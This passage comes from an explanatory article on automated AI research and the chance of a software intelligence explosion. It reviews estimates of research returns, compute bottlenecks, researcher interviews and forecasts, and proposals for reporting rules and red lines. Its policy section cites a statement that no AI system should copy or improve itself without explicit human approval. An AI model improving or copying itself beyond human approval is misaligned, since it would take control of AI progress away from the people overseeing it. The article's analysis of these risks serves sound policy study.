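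Chan and colleagues used averages of Ho and Whitfill's results to estimate how fast progress could become after full automation. Starting from a doubling time of 4.5 months, they found that progress would be ten times faster than today's after about a year and a half, if no other bottleneck appeared. The averages imply that doubling the research effort makes progress 2.6 times as fast, which is generous, since researchers who work in parallel often duplicate each other's work. If doubling the effort only doubled the speed, the same $r$ of about 1.4 would make progress ten times as fast after 23 months.

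Tadepalli objects to a different assumption, that enough weak researchers can replace a strong one. Any number of first-year students might still be unable to do the work of a leading AI researcher. Tadepalli therefore separates efficiency from capability, which is the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, and shows that both have to improve fast enough. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that still need people delay the rest, while gains in capability alone mean that the same processors have to cover more tasks.

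Tadepalli measured capability by the length of the tasks that AI completes half the time, which has doubled about every 131 days since 2023. The returns on capability were 3.45, with a range of 0.60 to 8.22, so efficiency is the likelier bottleneck. In 200,000 simulations with inputs drawn from the range of published evidence, the returns on capability and efficiency were both above 1 in 49% of cases. Tadepalli stresses that this is not the probability of an explosion. Nearly half of the uncertainty came from the rate at which efficiency improves, for which existing estimates differ tenfold.

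Even if $r$ is above 1, the acceleration may be slow. At $r = 1.07$, each doubling in the basic model takes only about 4% less time than the one before. If the first took a year, progress would become ten times as fast after 51 doublings, or about 20 years. That many doublings would multiply efficiency by about two quadrillion, so progress would probably reach a physical limit first. At $r = 2$, the same tenfold speed-up would take seven doublings, or about three years.

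### Whether computing power would hold research back

AI research needs processors both to run automated researchers and to run their experiments. Optimists argue that more and better researchers could choose experiments more carefully and learn more from small ones. Sceptics reply that researchers eventually have to test each idea at close to full scale.

The disagreement is about the elasticity of substitution, $\sigma$, which measures how easily one input can replace another. If $\sigma$ is above 1, extra researchers can make up for a shortage of processors. If it is below 1, the shortage eventually limits progress, however many researchers there are.

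Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, studied how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek changed their mix of staff and computing power between 2014 and 2024, as processors became cheaper relative to salaries. They estimated $\sigma$ at 2.58, which favours the optimists. But larger models may need larger experiments, so they also measured computing power by how many experiments near the size of the leading models it could support. On that measure, the estimate was −0.10. The theory doesn't allow negative values, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and at zero, extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

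The study had only 27 yearly observations, and Whitfill and Wu had to assume that every company always used a third as much computing power for research as for training. Cunningham and colleagues, however, cite an estimate that experiments took 90% of OpenAI's research and development computing in 2024 and final training runs only 10%.

Ho and Whitfill consider a middle case, with $\sigma = 1$, in which computing power accounts for about two-thirds of research input. If computing power stays fixed while the number of researchers grows, the effective returns $r$ fall to a third of their previous value. The highest estimate drops from 1.89 to 0.63, and progress slows down.

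A bottleneck can prevent runaway growth and still allow a very large acceleration. In *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson works through a formula equivalent to a $\sigma$ of about 0.83. Under this formula, an unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers would make software progress only about 30 times as fast, so a year's progress would take about 12 days.

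Sceptics also doubt that past gains came mainly from clever ideas. According to Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, most of the gains might have come from better data, and much of the measured gain in efficiency might have come from a few changes that work best in large training runs. If so, automated researchers with a fixed supply of processors might find much less to improve than the historical record suggests.

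### Whether the feedback is strong enough yet

Cunningham and colleagues tested whether today's AI already speeds up research enough for progress to keep accelerating without more people or processors. They estimate that raising a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index by one point requires software about 15% more efficient, and that efficiency has grown about as fast as research input. For progress to accelerate this way, each extra point must therefore make research at least 15% more productive.

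Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when AI had no clear effect on engineers' productivity. Anthropic's staff later reported a fourfold gain, which is only about 9% per point, compounded over the 16 points. Anthropic's October polls showed a twelvefold gain, but even that would average 15% per point only if the newest model scored no more than 18 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

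These averages cover the whole period, but Cunningham and colleagues think the gain per point has been rising. They don't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future. At first, this might be limited to work that computers can check quickly, such as making code run faster, while abilities that matter more to the wider economy improve slowly.

### What researchers expect

In August and September 2025, Field and colleagues interviewed 25 AI researchers about automated AI research. Seven worked at leading AI companies and four had left such companies. Nine were academics, three worked elsewhere in industry and two worked at nonprofits.

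Twenty of the 25 called the automation of AI research one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Field and colleagues give no direct count of those who thought it could lead to an intelligence explosion. Only two clearly rejected the idea that AI could improve itself recursively, but 16 expressed doubts about explosive growth because of technical constraints. At least 11 people therefore had such doubts and still considered the risk severe and urgent. These views are compatible because an unlikely event can be a serious risk if it would do enough harm.

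Researchers at AI companies mostly saw a clear path to automated research, while academics more often expected major obstacles. Some participants thought company researchers had seen more of the recent progress firsthand. Others pointed out that companies have an incentive to exaggerate, and that people who believe in rapid progress are more likely to join them.

The interviews show which arguments informed people find convincing, but not how common each view is in the field. Field and colleagues invited 182 people and interviewed 25. They found some by searching for papers on recursive self-improvement and others through personal contacts and recommendations. Even if the 25 had been a random sample, a view held by 20 of them could be held by anywhere from about 60% to 90% of all researchers. The interviews also took place before the large advances of 2026.

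In a METR study from August 2025, the median expert gave a 20% chance that growth in effective compute (computing power multiplied by software efficiency) would become three times as fast by 2029. Superforecasters, people with strong records of prediction, put the chance at 8%. In May 2026, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark gave a 60% chance that an AI system will be able to build its own successor by the end of 2028. That could happen without runaway self-improvement if each successor were only slightly better.

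Davidson and Houlden think there is about a 60% chance that a software intelligence explosion would compress more than three years of progress into less than one, and about a 20% chance that it would compress more than ten. They call their model a back-of-the-envelope calculation and have little confidence in its exact numbers.

### Automated research as a risk threshold

Some safety rules, such as Anthropic's early-warning threshold, treat automated AI research as a warning sign. A 2024 statement from the International Dialogues on AI Safety in Beijing goes further and says that no AI system should copy or improve itself without explicit human approval.

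The researchers Field and colleagues interviewed disagreed about such red lines. One problem is that a precise threshold may not match the danger. A limit on the share of code that AI writes would be easy to check, but Claude already writes most of Anthropic's code, and Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the feedback is not yet self-sustaining. A ban on "self-improvement" would be closer to the concern but much harder to apply, because it might cover ordinary tools that make code more efficient. Several participants preferred requiring companies to report what they are doing.

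Chan and colleagues find that current reporting rules, including those in California, New York and the European Union, either cover companies' internal use of AI for research poorly or don't specify what to measure. They propose standard reports on how much research AI does and how fast it is progressing. Companies would face stricter reporting and audits if their systems lead in AI research or pass a threshold of ability at it that policymakers would set. Governments could also limit how much capabilities may increase within a given period.

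Chan and colleagues also want companies to report how much of their research spending goes to staff, to experiments and to running AI systems that do research. Economists need these figures to estimate $r$ more accurately, and at present only the companies have them.
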